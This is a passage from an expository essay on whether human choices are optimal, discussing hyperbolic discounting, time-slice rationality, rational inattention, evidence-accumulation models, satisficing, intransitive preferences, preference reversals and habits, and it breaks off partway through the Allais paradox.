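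- **If she does foresee them,** she starts from the end. In week three she would put the job off, so in week two she is really choosing between 10 hours now and 22 hours later, which feel like 13.2. She will therefore do it in week two. In week one, that leaves a choice between 7 hours now and 10 hours next week, which feel like 6, so she waits a week and works 10 hours.

In either case she does what is best by her preferences at the time, given what she expects. To tell whether her delay in week one was an optimisation, we therefore need to know both the hours and what she thought she would do next. Foresight saved her 12 hours but did not prevent the first delay, and a week before it all began she would have preferred to do the job in 7 hours.

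Ainslie, a psychologist who did much of the early work on these reversals, thinks the formula with β and δ is a poor account of self-control. He prefers a true hyperbola, in which the weight on the future keeps falling with distance, but more and more slowly. In its simplest form, something t weeks away has weight 1/(1 + t). He argues that people with such preferences can strike self-enforcing bargains with their later selves.

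Suppose a late night out is worth 10 to someone that evening and leaves her worse off by 15 a week later. The later loss has weight 1/2, so it counts as 7.5, and she goes out. But suppose she believes that if she goes out tonight she will go out every week for the next ten weeks, and that if she stays in she will keep staying in. Then she compares the value of ten nights out, which is 10 + 5 + 3.3 and so on, about 29.3 in total, with the losses that follow, which are 7.5 + 5 + 3.75 and so on, about 30.3. She stays in, without anybody binding her and without choosing against her preferences.

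Ainslie's account is more flattering than the one in which a person's selves can only outwit each other, and it seems closer to how people keep resolutions. But it makes the view that each choice is an optimisation harder to test. Ainslie grants that, on his account, a person's incentives don't let us predict a unique preference. She might stay in because she expects to keep staying in, or go out because she expects to keep going out, and either would be the best choice given her expectation.

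### Rationality at a time

Strotz thought that there was "nothing patently irrational" about being in conflict with oneself over time. The philosopher Brian Hedden has given a general argument for something like this, which he calls time-slice rationality. A time-slice is a person as she is at one time. Hedden, in *Time-Slice Rationality*, makes two claims:

- What attitudes someone ought to have at a time doesn't depend directly on the attitudes she has at other times.
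- In working out what attitudes to have, she should treat her own past and future attitudes as she would treat another person's.

Hedden imagines Frank, a physicist who believes a different interpretation of quantum mechanics at breakfast, mid-morning, lunch and tea, though he has learned nothing new. He compares Frank with a dozen physicists at a conference who each believe a different interpretation. We tend to think that Frank is irrational but that the physicists at the conference may not be. Hedden explains this difference by their evidence. The physicists at the conference have different evidence, while Frank had the same evidence all day, and the same evidence ought to lead to the same belief. So for at least part of the day, Frank's beliefs were wrong for the evidence he had at the time. Hedden can therefore explain why Frank is irrational without the duty to agree with oneself over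 time that the comparison seems to suggest.

Hedden's main argument uses a science-fiction case. A machine destroys a woman in New York and builds two perfect copies of her, one in Los Angeles and one in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either copy is the same person as the original. But we don't have to settle this to know what the woman in Los Angeles should believe, because we only need to know her evidence. Hedden concludes that rationality doesn't depend on who is the same person as whom. He adds that being rational means being sensible from one's own perspective, which consists of one's present state of mind, so the past matters only through its effects on that state.

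The paper is about belief, but Hedden's book makes both claims about rationality in general, according to Lenman's review in *Reasons without Humans*. Lenman found the book ingenious but somewhat maddening. Hedden had already argued against money pumps in his thesis, *Consistency in Choice and Credence* (2012), objecting that their proponents draw conclusions about what someone should prefer from how she will behave over time.

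The argument may have more radical consequences for preferences than for beliefs. Evidence usually changes slowly, so a person who follows it will have fairly steady beliefs, but nothing so obvious keeps her preferences steady. If Hedden is right, she could want to be a novelist in the morning and a diplomat in the afternoon without breaking any rule about how her preferences should fit together over time.

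Many people will find this hard to accept. A review of *Reasons without Persons*, Hedden's book, points out that nobody finishes a degree without choosing a subject and then staying with it for years. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) argues for at least one rule that extends over time, which is to fill in the details of one's rough plans. Hedden could reply to the review that a student needs no duty to her earlier self, because once she has done half a degree, finishing it is usually her best option each term. That seems right for most degrees. It works less well for someone who has a rough plan to travel in the summer and finds every destination equally attractive, since her present preferences give her no reason to get on with choosing one.

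Hedden's claims are also about what rationality requires, so they don't show that anyone optimises at each moment. But they remove one reason to treat a change of preference as a mistake.

### When every choice is the best one and the result is bad

A person can do what she most prefers at every step and predictably end up with something she likes less than what she could have had. This can happen even if her preferences don't change. Hedden (2015), in *Options and Diachronic Tragedy*, compares such cases to tragedies in which the protagonist can foresee that his own desires will ruin him.

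In 1963 the economist Paul Samuelson wrote about a colleague who refused a bet on a coin toss in which he would win $200 or lose $100, but said he would gladly accept a hundred such bets. The hundred bets have an average gain of $5,000 and only about a 0.04% chance of an overall loss. Samuelson assumed that the colleague would also refuse a single bet at any level of wealth the other bets could leave him with.

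Samuelson proved that such a person isn't maximising expected utility. However the first ninety-nine of a hundred bets turn out, he would refuse the last one at the wealth he would then have. By independence, he should therefore prefer ninety-nine bets to a hundred. By the same argument, he should prefer ninety-eight to ninety-nine, and so on down to none.

Suppose somebody offers him the bets one at a time and tosses the coin after each. He will refuse the hundredth, whatever has happened before. He knows this at the ninety-ninth, which is therefore in effect his last bet, so he refuses that too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier bet, so he refuses all hundred, though he would rather have taken them all.

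His position is like that of herders who ruin a shared pasture by each grazing one more cow. At the first bet, he would accept if he could count on himself to accept enough of the later ones. But the self who faces the last bet will prefer to refuse, whatever the earlier selves did, and he can't choose for that self. He can only hope that it accepts, or remove its option to refuse. He should be willing to pay for all hundred bets if they were sold as a package.

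He could also resolve at the start to accept every bet, but keeping to that plan would break claim (a) at the last bet, as it did in Gustafsson's lock-in case. Opponents can add that if such resolve is rational here, it should be just as rational for two strangers to resolve to cooperate when both would gain by cooperating but each would gain more by cheating, and few economists believe that. The comparison isn't entirely convincing, since people can usually rely on their own resolutions more than on strangers.

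The colleague who refuses all the bets, by contrast, satisfies (a) and (b) every time and fails only (c), the condition that he maximises expected utility. The view that people optimise moment by moment allows for him, because it doesn't require a momentary ranking to obey independence. The mixture model requires only that each ranking be transitive, so it also allows for the mother who would rather toss a coin for the treat. Laibson's formula, however, takes the expected value of utility when the future is uncertain, so his consumer satisfies (c) at every moment.

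### Goals that come from one's surroundings

In an online discussion in 2014, one participant doubted that utility functions can describe what people value, because people pick up their goals from their surroundings. He had woken up that day wanting to spend his life writing fiction. After reading some emails he wanted to design educational games, and by the time he wrote his comment he wanted to work on the philosophy of AI. He also imagined a student who tosses a coin to choose between two colleges. The student will fall in love and marry at either college, but with a different person at each. It makes little sense to ask which college better satisfies the student's romantic preferences at the time of the toss, because he will acquire the relevant ones only by living with one person or the other.

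Someone replied that people can still have utility functions that change over time. Others suggested that the student's preferences are really about whole histories of the world, or that people want a certain career only as a means to simpler things they want all their lives.

The first reply is the simplest version of the view that people optimise according to preferences that change. It explains the man who had three ambitions in a day well enough. But it sets no limit on how the utility function may change, so it is open to Stigler and Becker's complaint that a change of taste can explain any behaviour. The triangle inequality and Laibson's formula do set limits, which makes them much better hypotheses, even if they turn out to be false.

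The reply also doesn't help us compare the student's two possible lives. He will have one utility function if he goes to the first college and another if he goes to the second. The zero and unit of each are arbitrary, so we can't say which life would give him more utility. Strotz saw the same difficulty in ordinary saving. He wrote that a person over time is "an infinity of individuals", and that asking what she really wants is like asking what a family wants when its members disagree.

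Strotz suggested letting people bind themselves, as long as the restrictions began a couple of years later. A person deciding today how to divide her money between two distant years isn't swayed by either being close, so she is probably as good a judge as anyone of how much each year matters.

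## The view that each choice is the best a limited mind can do

Someone may buy one brand of coffee on Monday and another on Tuesday even though she wants the same thing on both days. Comparing the brands properly takes time and attention, and may not be worth the trouble if they are much alike. On this view, people's choices look inconsistent because thinking, attending and remembering take time and effort, and the choices are optimal once we take that into account.

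Stigler argued in 1961 that shoppers weigh the time it takes to collect prices against the money it saves them. Later theories also account for the effort of taking in information that is already in front of us and thinking about it.

### Paying for information

The economist Christopher Sims proposed a way of pricing attention, called rational inattention. Suppose a person learns about her options by asking yes-or-no questions, and each question costs her something. She needs two questions to settle which of four equally likely possibilities is true, and three questions for eight. Entropy extends this count to possibilities that aren't equally likely. If their probabilities are p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is −(p₁·log p₁ + p₂·log p₂ + …). The information she uses is the amount by which she expects entropy to fall. She decides what to find out, and what to pick once she knows it, so as to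 maximise

expected utility − λ × information used

where λ is the price of a unit of information. She is free to learn a lot about one thing and ignore another, and to settle for answers that are only probably right.

Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, worked out how such a person chooses from a list of options. If the options' true utilities are v₁, v₂ and so on, she picks option i with probability

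P(i) = wᵢ·exp(vᵢ/λ) / [w₁·exp(v₁/λ) + w₂·exp(v₂/λ) + …]

The weight wᵢ is her chance of picking option i, averaged over everything she thinks might be true. It depends on her prior beliefs and on λ, but not on how good the option really is.

If two options look alike beforehand, their weights are equal and cancel out. Suppose one is in fact better by 1. She picks it 73% of the time if λ is 1, and 88% of the time if λ is 0.5. Doubling the stakes has the same effect as halving λ, so she makes fewer mistakes when more depends on the choice. The simplest model of slips doesn't predict this, because its error rate is the same whatever the stakes. With equal weights, the formula is the multinomial logit, which economists had long used to describe choices and machine-learning researchers use to infer what people want.

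The weights can also make her mistakes favour one option. Suppose a shopper thinks there is a 64% chance that her usual brand is better by 1, and that otherwise the other brand is better by 1. With λ at 1, her best strategy gives her usual brand a weight of about 0.8. When the other brand is better, she buys it only 40% of the time. Random slips alone could never make her choose the better brand less than half the time. If she were more than about 73% sure that her usual brand was better, she would buy it every time without comparing.

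A new option can also make an old one more popular. Suppose a contract will go to firm A with probability 1/4 and otherwise to firm B. An investor can buy a bond, worth 0.5 to her whatever happens, or shares in A, worth 1 if A wins the contract and 0 if it doesn't. If λ is 0.5, it isn't worth finding out who will win, and she always buys the bond. If she can also buy shares in B, worth 10 if B wins and −10 if it loses, so much is at stake that she finds out who will win, and she buys A's shares if it is A. Her chance of buying A's shares rises from zero to about one in four. This increase couldn't happen in the mixture model, in which her ranking of the options varies at random from one choice to the next.

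The investor's tastes never change, and she always picks the option with the highest expected utility given what she has found out, so (a) holds. But (b) fails, because the menu affects what she chooses to find out, and that affects how she ranks A's shares against the bond.

Matějka and McKay's model also avoids an old problem with the plain logit formula. Suppose a commuter is equally likely to take the train or a red bus, and the bus company adds a blue bus that she knows is exactly as fast as the red one. The plain formula gives each of the three options a third of her trips, so she takes the train less often even though the new bus differs from the old one only in colour. A rationally inattentive commuter ignores the duplicate and still takes the train half the time.

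### Gathering evidence until it is enough

None of this predicts how long a choice will take. Psychologists predict that with models in which a person gathers noisy evidence until she has enough. Malhotra, Leslie and colleagues (2017), in *Time-varying decision boundaries*, describe a financial adviser who must say whether an asset is rising or falling. She watches its value go up or down one step at a time, earns a commission if she is right and pays a penalty if she is wrong. She can watch each asset for as long as she likes, but the longer she watches, the fewer she will get through.

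Suppose a person is judging whether an asset is rising or falling. A rising asset goes up in 60% of steps, a falling one goes down in 60%, and she answers as soon as one direction leads by three. She will be right 77% of the time, after about eight observations on average. Waiting for a lead of five raises her accuracy to 88% but takes about nineteen observations on average. The lead she waits for is her decision boundary. In the continuous version, the drift-diffusion model, the evidence drifts towards one of two boundaries while noise pushes it back and forth, and it drifts faster when the options are easier to tell apart.

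If all the assets are equally hard to judge, she should keep the same boundary however long she has been watching. An up and a down cancel out, so a lead of three is as strong evidence after a hundred observations as after ten, and one more observation is worth as much at either point. The statistician Abraham Wald proved that a fixed boundary reaches a given accuracy with the fewest observations on average.

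Now suppose that some of the assets move like a fair coin, so that she learns nothing by watching them. If she has watched for a long time without seeing a clear lead, she probably has one of these, and she should guess and move on. Malhotra and colleagues show that the best boundary in this case falls to zero as she watches, even if she has no deadline and observations are free. But if the assets are a mix of easy and moderately hard ones, the best boundary stays level or rises. After a long wait, she can infer that this asset is one of the harder ones. With a harder asset, the same lead is weaker evidence, but more watching still helps.

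Choosing lunch is a different problem, because there is no correct answer and the diner's reward is whatever she picks. Tajima, Drugowitsch and Pouget (2016), in *Optimal policy for value-based decision-making*, consider someone who isn't sure how much she would enjoy either of two menus. Thinking about each course improves her estimates, but she loses something with every second, since she may miss the waiter. If she decides now, she can expect the higher of her two estimates. If she thinks a little longer, she can expect the higher of two slightly better estimates, minus the loss from the delay. She should choose as soon as thinking longer no longer has the higher expected value. In the basic case, only the difference between her estimates matters, and the difference she needs before choosing should shrink with time, because further thought changes her estimates less and less. Tajima and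 colleagues add that such a model can stop being optimal if her utility isn't proportional to the reward.

These models predict that people will take longer over close choices. A diner can reasonably spend ten minutes deciding between two excellent lunches, because she can't know that they are equally good until she has thought about them, and a falling boundary limits the time she wastes. *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (2022) reports that choices in chess also fit models of this kind, which predict that people decide both sooner and better when they have strong signals about which move is best.

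It is much less clear that people set their boundaries in the best place. In simple perceptual tasks, researchers found that people gather more evidence before deciding than they would with the boundary that earns the most per minute. *Overcoming Indecision by Changing the Decision Boundary* describes several studies that favour falling boundaries, while *Single-trial dynamics explain magnitude sensitive decision making* cites others that found little or no support for them in humans. Malhotra and colleagues suggest that the findings may conflict because the experiments mixed easy and hard trials differently. This is plausible, since the best boundary falls only for some mixtures.

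Fitting these models to choices and response times can also mislead. *Misspecified models create the appearance of adaptive control during value-based choice* re-examined an experiment in which people chose between two abstract pictures with different values and seemed to adjust their mental effort to suit each choice. The earlier analysis assumed that they gave both pictures equal weight, but they gave the better one about five times as much weight as the other. Once the model allowed for features like this, the evidence of adjustment disappeared.

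### The best procedure rather than the best act

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, apply the idea of limited resources to the whole mind. They ask which mental procedure is best for a given brain in a given environment, rather than which act is best. The best procedure is the one that maximises

expected utility of the result − expected cost of the time and mental resources used

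The best procedure for a limited mind might be a long calculation, or just taking the first option that is good enough. To find it, a researcher describes the problem people are solving, lists the mental operations they could use and the time and effort each takes, and works out which procedure is best. She then compares the procedure's predictions with what people do and, if the two differ, revises her assumptions and tries again.

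A good example is an old puzzle called probability matching. Suppose one of two buttons pays out in each round, the left one 70% of the time and the right one 30%. Someone who always pressed left would win 70% of rounds. But people tend to press left only about 70% of the time, which wins 58% of rounds (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

This behaviour can be optimal when thinking takes time, although it looks like a failure to optimise. A person who decides by imagining one round and pressing whichever button pays out in it will press left 70% of the time. If she imagined three rounds and went with the majority, she would press left 78% of the time and win 61% of rounds, a small gain for three times as much thought. Vul and colleagues calculated in 2014 that imagining a single round is best if pressing the button takes at most three times as long as imagining a round. More thought becomes worthwhile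 as the stakes rise, and in experiments people do move towards always pressing the better button when more money is at stake.

The weak point is the assumption that she has to imagine a round each time. Once she has noticed that the left button pays more often, she could press it every time without thinking, and she would win more. So matching is the best procedure only if something prevents her from doing this.

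Lieder and Griffiths explain in a similar way why people's numerical estimates stay too close to their first guesses. Each correction takes time, and at some point another one isn't worth making.

### Choosing the costs after seeing the choices

We can make many choices look optimal if we choose the cost of information after seeing what people did. In *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention*, Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues (2020) proved a precise version of this for all models in which a person adds random noise to the value of each option and picks the highest total. For any one set of prior beliefs, a rationally inattentive person with a suitable cost can have the same choice probabilities as in any of these models. So in that setting, we can't tell from choices alone whether her tastes fluctuate or attention takes effort.

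The theory still rules out some behaviour, even if we know nothing about the cost of attention. Suppose someone answers equally hard questions, and gets 90% right when a correct answer pays $1 but only 70% right when it pays $10. On average, one question of each kind earns her $0.90 + $7 = $7.90. If she had given each kind the attention she gave the other, she would have earned $0.70 + $9 = $9.70 for the same total effort, so no cost of attention could make her behaviour optimal.

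Caplin and Dean (2014), in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, devised a general test of whether people acquire information optimally when doing so takes effort. In simple cases, their subjects adjusted to incentives. Dean and Neligh (2023), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, also found that people adjust their attention to incentives as the theory predicts, but not in the way they would if the effort required were proportional to the reduction in entropy. A more flexible relationship between effort and information fitted better, so the exponential rule is at best an approximation.

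*Attention and Social Learning* (2026) shows how hard it can be to tell whether a choice is the best a limited mind can do. Subjects chose how much attention to pay to a grid, knowing that they would also learn from a peer who had either a large or a small incentive to be accurate. They should have paid more attention when the peer's incentive was small, because that peer was a less reliable guide. They paid less, although the difference was not statistically significant among those who understood how incentives affected their peers. This behaviour contradicts a broad family of information costs that includes Sims's. Some other cost would fit it, but the right explanation may instead be that subjects couldn't work out how the peer's incentive should affect their own attention, or that they just wanted to beat the peer.

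A better test measures the benefits and drawbacks independently of the choices. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* does this for the benefits, using a chess engine to calculate how much players stand to gain from thinking. Players took longer over moves when they had more to gain from thinking, and also allowed for the drawback of using up time. This is good evidence that people think harder when it is more useful, but not that they think for exactly the right length of time.

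In *What Is Worth Representing?* (2026), 70 people learning about causes could choose how finely to observe them. Across tasks, the share of medium-detail choices rose from 35% to 46%, and the share of coarse ones fell from 25% to 17%. If people only wanted to save effort, they should have moved towards the coarse option. The researchers also tested rival explanations on tasks they hadn't used to fit them, which is a safeguard, though it doesn't set the costs in advance.

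Lieder and Griffiths report a more impressive prediction. Given assumptions about the effort that thinking takes, a computer program worked out the best procedures for choosing among gambles. One, which nobody had described before, was to look only at each gamble's payoff in the most probable event and take the first gamble for which that payoff is high enough. A later experiment found that people use this procedure in the problems for which it is best. In planning tasks, people's performance was impressive but not optimal, even allowing for the effort that thinking takes. They achieved about 86% of the best possible trade-off between good decisions and time, and their mental steps agreed with the best procedure about 55% of the time.

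### The cost of choosing a procedure

Suppose someone wants to think for exactly as long as it is worthwhile. She has to work out how much her choice would improve if she thought further, which itself takes thought. She could first ask whether that calculation is worth making, but answering this requires another calculation, and so on without end. The problem is especially bad for rational inattention, because choosing the best questions to ask is often harder than making the choice they are meant to help with.

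Lieder and Griffiths reply that people don't have to solve this problem when they make a decision, because they usually already have a good procedure from evolution, childhood development and experience. A person only has to use it, much as a cyclist leans into a bend without calculating the angle.

This stops the regress, but a procedure that does best on average over the situations that shaped it will do badly in some of them. In those situations, another procedure might have led her to something she likes better with no more effort. If so, her choice is not the best she could have made, even with her limits. If she would also have ranked the other option higher at the time, (a) is false of her choice too.

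People also have to select a procedure for each situation, and Lieder and Griffiths accept that people may need rough rules to do so. They therefore don't expect anyone's procedures to be perfect, and they think it is too early to know how close people come. They use optimality mainly as a working assumption for discovering how the mind works, and this use doesn't require every choice, or even every procedure, to be the best available.

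## The view that many choices maximise nothing

People may often choose by a process that never ranks their options. Any ranking that fits such a choice is one that an observer wrote down afterwards.

The view that many choices maximise nothing goes further than saying that people don't calculate utilities. People can satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory without calculating utilities, so a defender of the view also has to show that what a person chooses depends on things her ranking of the options could hardly include, such as the order in which she saw them or how the question was worded.

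### Stopping at the first option that is good enough

In 1956, the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon criticised the assumption that people maximise. According to Slovic's *The Construction of Preference*, Simon proposed instead that people "satisfice", meaning that because their powers of thought are limited, they aim for a satisfactory result, which may not be the best one.

Suppose someone needs a flat that costs at most $1,500 a month and is within half an hour of her work. An agent shows her flats one at a time, and she takes the first that meets both conditions. She never compares two flats, so she doesn't need to decide whether a lower rent is worth a longer journey.

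If the third flat is acceptable, she takes it and never sees the fourth, which she might have liked more. If the fourth is also acceptable, she would have taken it instead had the agent showing the flats swapped the two. An observer who always saw her visit the flats in the same order could fit a ranking to her choices by listing the acceptable flats in that order, but the ranking would reflect the agent's schedule and not her taste in flats.

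She sorts flats into acceptable and unacceptable, which one could call a ranking with two levels. Any acceptable flat is then a top option, so (a) holds in a weak sense. But the ranking can't explain why she took the third flat and not the fourth.

### Looking at one feature and then another

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, studied a rule called a lexicographic semiorder. A person using it first compares two options on the feature she cares about most. If they differ by more than a set threshold, she picks the one that is better on that feature. Otherwise she picks the one that is better on the next feature. For example, an employer who mainly wants intelligence, but knows that test scores are unreliable, might ignore gaps of up to three IQ points and hire the more experienced candidate.

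Tversky used these five lotteries, each of which pays nothing if the player doesn't win:

| Lottery | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Suppose someone looks first at the chances of winning and ignores differences of 2/24 or less.

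- Between a and c, the chances differ by 2/24, so she goes by the prize and picks a.
- Between c and e, they also differ by 2/24, so she picks c.
- Between a and e, they differ by 4/24, which is too much to ignore, so she picks e.

Her choices form a circle. If we offered her all three lotteries at once, none would rank highest, because she would swap each one for one of the others. The rule applies only to pairs, and she never decides what a lottery is worth on its own.

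Tversky showed students the chances as black sectors on a disc, without numbers, so that small differences were easy to ignore. From 18 students, he selected eight whose early choices suggested they might use the rule, and had them choose between each pair of gambles 20 times over five weeks. One student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but a over e only 15%. Another explained that he went for the higher prize when the chances were close and the better chance when they weren't. He didn't think this could make his choices circular, but he wasn't sure. Such people may be rare. *Testing transitivity of preferences using linked designs* (Birnbaum and Bahra, 2012) found only one person in 136 whose circular choices in two sets of gambles might fit a single rule of this kind.

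People's preferences can also form a circle even when they ignore nothing. Suppose a buyer compares cars feature by feature and adds up the advantages, counting a gap in comfort as twice its size and a gap in safety as the square of its size. Car A scores 1 for safety and 7 for comfort, car B scores 3 and 4, and car C scores 5 and 1. She prefers A to B because A's comfort advantage counts as 6 and B's safety advantage as 4, and she prefers B to C for the same reason. But she prefers C to A, because C's safety advantage counts as 16 and A's comfort advantage as 12. Tversky proved that with three or more features, this way of comparing options is sure to be transitive only if every gap counts in proportion to its size.

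### Making up an answer when someone asks

Slovic thinks that people form many of their preferences when they are asked about them, rather than looking them up in a complete list. He quotes a joke about a baseball umpire who says of his decisions that "they ain't nothing till I call them". People pick out whatever considerations the question makes prominent and put together an answer from those, so a different question about the same options can get a conflicting answer.

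Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, tested this with pairs of bets. One pair was:

- a safer bet, with a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
- a riskier bet, with a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

On average, each bet is worth about $3.95. Lichtenstein and Slovic asked 173 students which bet in each pair they would rather play, and later asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of these students, 127 put a higher price on the riskier bet every time they had chosen the safer one. Students rarely did the opposite, choosing the riskier bet but putting a higher price on the safer one. Lichtenstein and Slovic also tested whether random mistakes could explain the answers, but found no error rates that fitted, even when they allowed different rates for choosing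 and pricing.

Their explanation is that people choose and price in different ways. When choosing, people pay most attention to the chances, and 99% looks much better than 33%. When pricing, they start from the prize, since it is already in dollars, and adjust it downwards, usually by too little. Some multiply the prize by the chance of winning it and forget the possible loss, which gives $3.96 for the safer bet and $5.28 for the riskier one.

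In a third experiment, 14 students played for real money after long instructions, and 11 of them still reversed at least once. When the researchers interviewed those 11, six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three changed one only after hearing how a money pump would work on them, and two refused. In an interview that Lichtenstein and Slovic transcribed, a student agrees to buy the riskier bet for 550 points, swap it for the safer one and sell that for 401. He laughs and admits that this could go on indefinitely. But he won't lower his price for the riskier bet below 400, because he wouldn't really part with it for that, and he would still be happier playing the safer one. The nine who changed an answer had made a mistake by their own standards, but it is harder to say that he had.

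The economists Grether and Plott wrote in 1979 that such reversals suggest that "no optimization principles of any sort lie behind even the simplest of human choices". They ran their own experiments to try to discredit the finding, but the reversals persisted.

Later work makes their conclusion look too strong, at least for bets. Slovic and two colleagues offered people who had reversed a choice between each bet and a sum of cash between the two prices they had named. Anyone who took the cash over the riskier bet had asked too much for that bet. Only about 10% of the reversals involved circular choices. In the rest, people's choices were consistent with each other but not with their prices, mostly because they had overpriced the riskier bet. So a single ranking could explain most of these people's choices, though not their prices. Someone who asks $5.28 for a bet she would swap for $4.50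 will turn down offers she would rather accept, so (a) is false of the price she named.

With other options, it is much less clear which answer was the mistake. In another study that Slovic describes, people tended to choose cleaner air over a better computer but put a higher cash value on the computer, and 41% of them reversed their preference between the two tasks. A computer is easy to price, but people look for reasons when they choose, and cleaner air is the nobler reason. Slovic quotes the psychologist Krantz, who suggests that there may be nothing to maximise in such cases, because people have many goals that they can't measure against one another.

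Even the act of deciding seems to create preferences that don't last. Simon (2008; not Herbert Simon) found that people's preferences shifted as they made a decision, but returned to their earlier state within a week in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. If people had been discovering what they wanted all along, we would expect the new preferences to last longer.

### Repeating what one did before

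*On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* describes a common account of habits, in which people learn from past rewards how good an action usually is and pick the action with the highest learned value. Someone with such a habit is still maximising learned value, although the values she has learned may be out of date.

Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), in *Habits without Values*, model habits that involve no values at all. The person starts with a situation and her record of what she did in it before. Each time she does something, her tendency to do it again grows, however it turned out. In the version of such a model in *Using recurrent neural network to estimate irreducible stochasticity in human choice behavior*, each action has a strength H, which starts at 0.5 and changes after every choice:

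- for the action she took, new H = H + α × (1 − H)
- for any other action, new H = H − α × H

The learning rate α is between 0 and 1, and rewards don't appear anywhere. Suppose α is 0.2 and a commuter with two roads to choose from takes the same one five times. That road's strength rises to 0.84 and the other's falls to 0.16. If she then chooses with probabilities proportional to exp(5H), she will take the familiar road 97% of the time.

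The two accounts disagree about how to break a habit. In The Brown Daily Herald's *Study suggests habits formed by repetition not reward* (2019), Shenhav explains that if habits depend on values, learning that the outcome has become worse should be enough to break one. If they don't, a person has to relearn the behaviour itself.

If the commuter prefers the faster road this morning but takes the slower one out of habit, (a) is false of her choice. Someone could say that she maximised H, but H only records what she has done before.

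### A decision procedure without a utility function

Contributors to an online forum on rationality have argued about whether people have utility functions. One agreed that people have an algorithm for making decisions but objected to calling it a utility function. An opponent replied that we can describe any decision procedure as maximising utility if, at each moment, we assign a utility of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else. That makes the claim that people maximise expected utility over time only trivially true. As another contributor observed, it also leaves out what happens inside the person's head.

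Contrary to another complaint, the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem doesn't require people to know exact probabilities and utilities or to calculate with them in time to act. It only describes a pattern of preferences. Clifton similarly argues, in a jointly written post, that arguments like the money pump don't tell a person what procedure to use.

One contributor asked why, if ordinary people really lack utility functions, nobody on the forum had got rich by running money pumps on them. He answered that most people turn down clever-looking bets because they suspect a trick.

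A more serious objection is that the theorem is useful only if people are trying to maximise something. The contributor who raised it described a man who wants a relationship when he is single and wants to be single when he is in one. Money pumps look damning because we assume that having less money is worse, but we have no such standard for this man's life. Perhaps he likes to alternate, as people alternate between sleeping and waking. Someone proposed asking him. Someone else imagined a pill that would stop him switching, so that he would stay either single or with his current partner for ever, and guessed that he might refuse it. If he refuses the pill and doesn't like alternating either, there may be no fact about which life he ranks highest.

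### Whether the simple rule is the best one available

The main reply is that a simple rule may be the best one for someone with limited time and attention. Lichtenstein and Slovic raised this reply themselves, following Tversky. A shortcut could save effort and give nearly the best possible results, provided nobody designs the options to exploit it.

This is quite plausible for Tversky's lotteries. Someone who picks the larger prize when comparing neighbouring lotteries gives up at most about 12 cents on average. Picking the larger prize between a and e would lose her about 37 cents on average, and there she picks the better chance of winning instead.

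Satisficing can also be optimal. Suppose each flat's value to our flat-hunter is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Each viewing takes time and trouble equivalent to a loss of 2 on the same scale. If she has found a flat worth r, one more viewing will improve on it by (100 − r)²/200 on average. This equals 2 when r is 80, so her best policy is to take the first flat worth at least 80.

The reply doesn't show that people rank their options when they choose, though, because even the best rule a person could have may lead her to a choice without any ranking of what is on offer. So the two views can both be right about the same choice. They conflict over whether people's rules change when a different rule would be better.

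We can test this by changing how much a rule costs people and seeing whether they adjust it. If each viewing cost the flat-hunter 8 instead of 2, she should accept any flat worth 60 or more. If she lowers her standard by about that much, this supports the view that she is doing the best she can with limited time. If she still holds out for 80, she is just following a fixed standard.

Tversky came close to running this test. He gave 36 other students three sets of lotteries. In the original set, 13 students chose by prize between most pairs of neighbouring lotteries, but by the chances of winning between a and e. When he doubled the gaps between the chances, which made ignoring them more than twice as costly, only six did so. This fits the reply, but it also fits a fixed threshold, since the wider gaps might exceed it. When he kept the original chances and shrank the gaps between the prizes,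 eight did so, although someone with a fixed threshold for chances should have ignored the same differences as before. The numbers are small, but they suggest that some students weren't applying the rule mechanically.

The evidence on preference reversals is less favourable to the reply. If people reverse because careful pricing isn't worth the trouble, they should reverse less often when more money is at stake. Slovic reports that several economists raised the stakes and still found many reversals. Two later teams eliminated them, but in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Defenders of the reply can say that people didn't know a better way to price bets until they learned one in the market. That is reasonable, but it means that a person's procedure is at most the best of those she has already learned.

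The clearest test of habit would be to make people repeat an action without giving them a reason to prefer it. Suppose roadworks force our commuter to take the slow road for a month, though she already knows both roads well enough to drive either without thinking. The month teaches her nothing in favour of the slow road, and taking it saves her no effort. If she is more likely to take it after the roadworks than she was before them, she is repeating herself for no benefit, as Miller and colleagues would predict.

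All of these tests need a measure of how good the result is for the person that doesn't depend on her choices. Money or travelling time is often enough. But to find the best procedure for choosing between cleaner air and a better computer, we would need to know how much she values each, and if Slovic is right, she may not form those values until someone asks her.

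## Whether people reject the independence axiom or misapply it

Independence is the axiom that a part shared by two lotteries shouldn't affect the choice between them. Several teams of researchers have asked people whose choices broke it whether they considered those choices mistakes, to find out whether people reject the axiom or accept it and misapply it.

### Allais's two problems

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published two problems that have challenged expected utility theory ever since. The prizes in the first were 100 million and 500 million francs, which later experimenters changed to $1 million and $5 million. Suppose someone will draw one of 100 numbered tickets. She first chooses between options A and B, then between C and D.

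| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people choose A in the first question and D in the second. A makes them rich for certain, while B might leave them with nothing. In the second question they will probably win nothing whichever option they choose, and a 10% chance looks much like an 11% chance, so they choose the bigger prize.

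No utility function fits both answers. Let the utility of nothing be 0. If she prefers A to B, then

u($1m) > 0.10·u($5m) + 0.89·u($1m)

and subtracting 0.89·u($1m) from both sides gives
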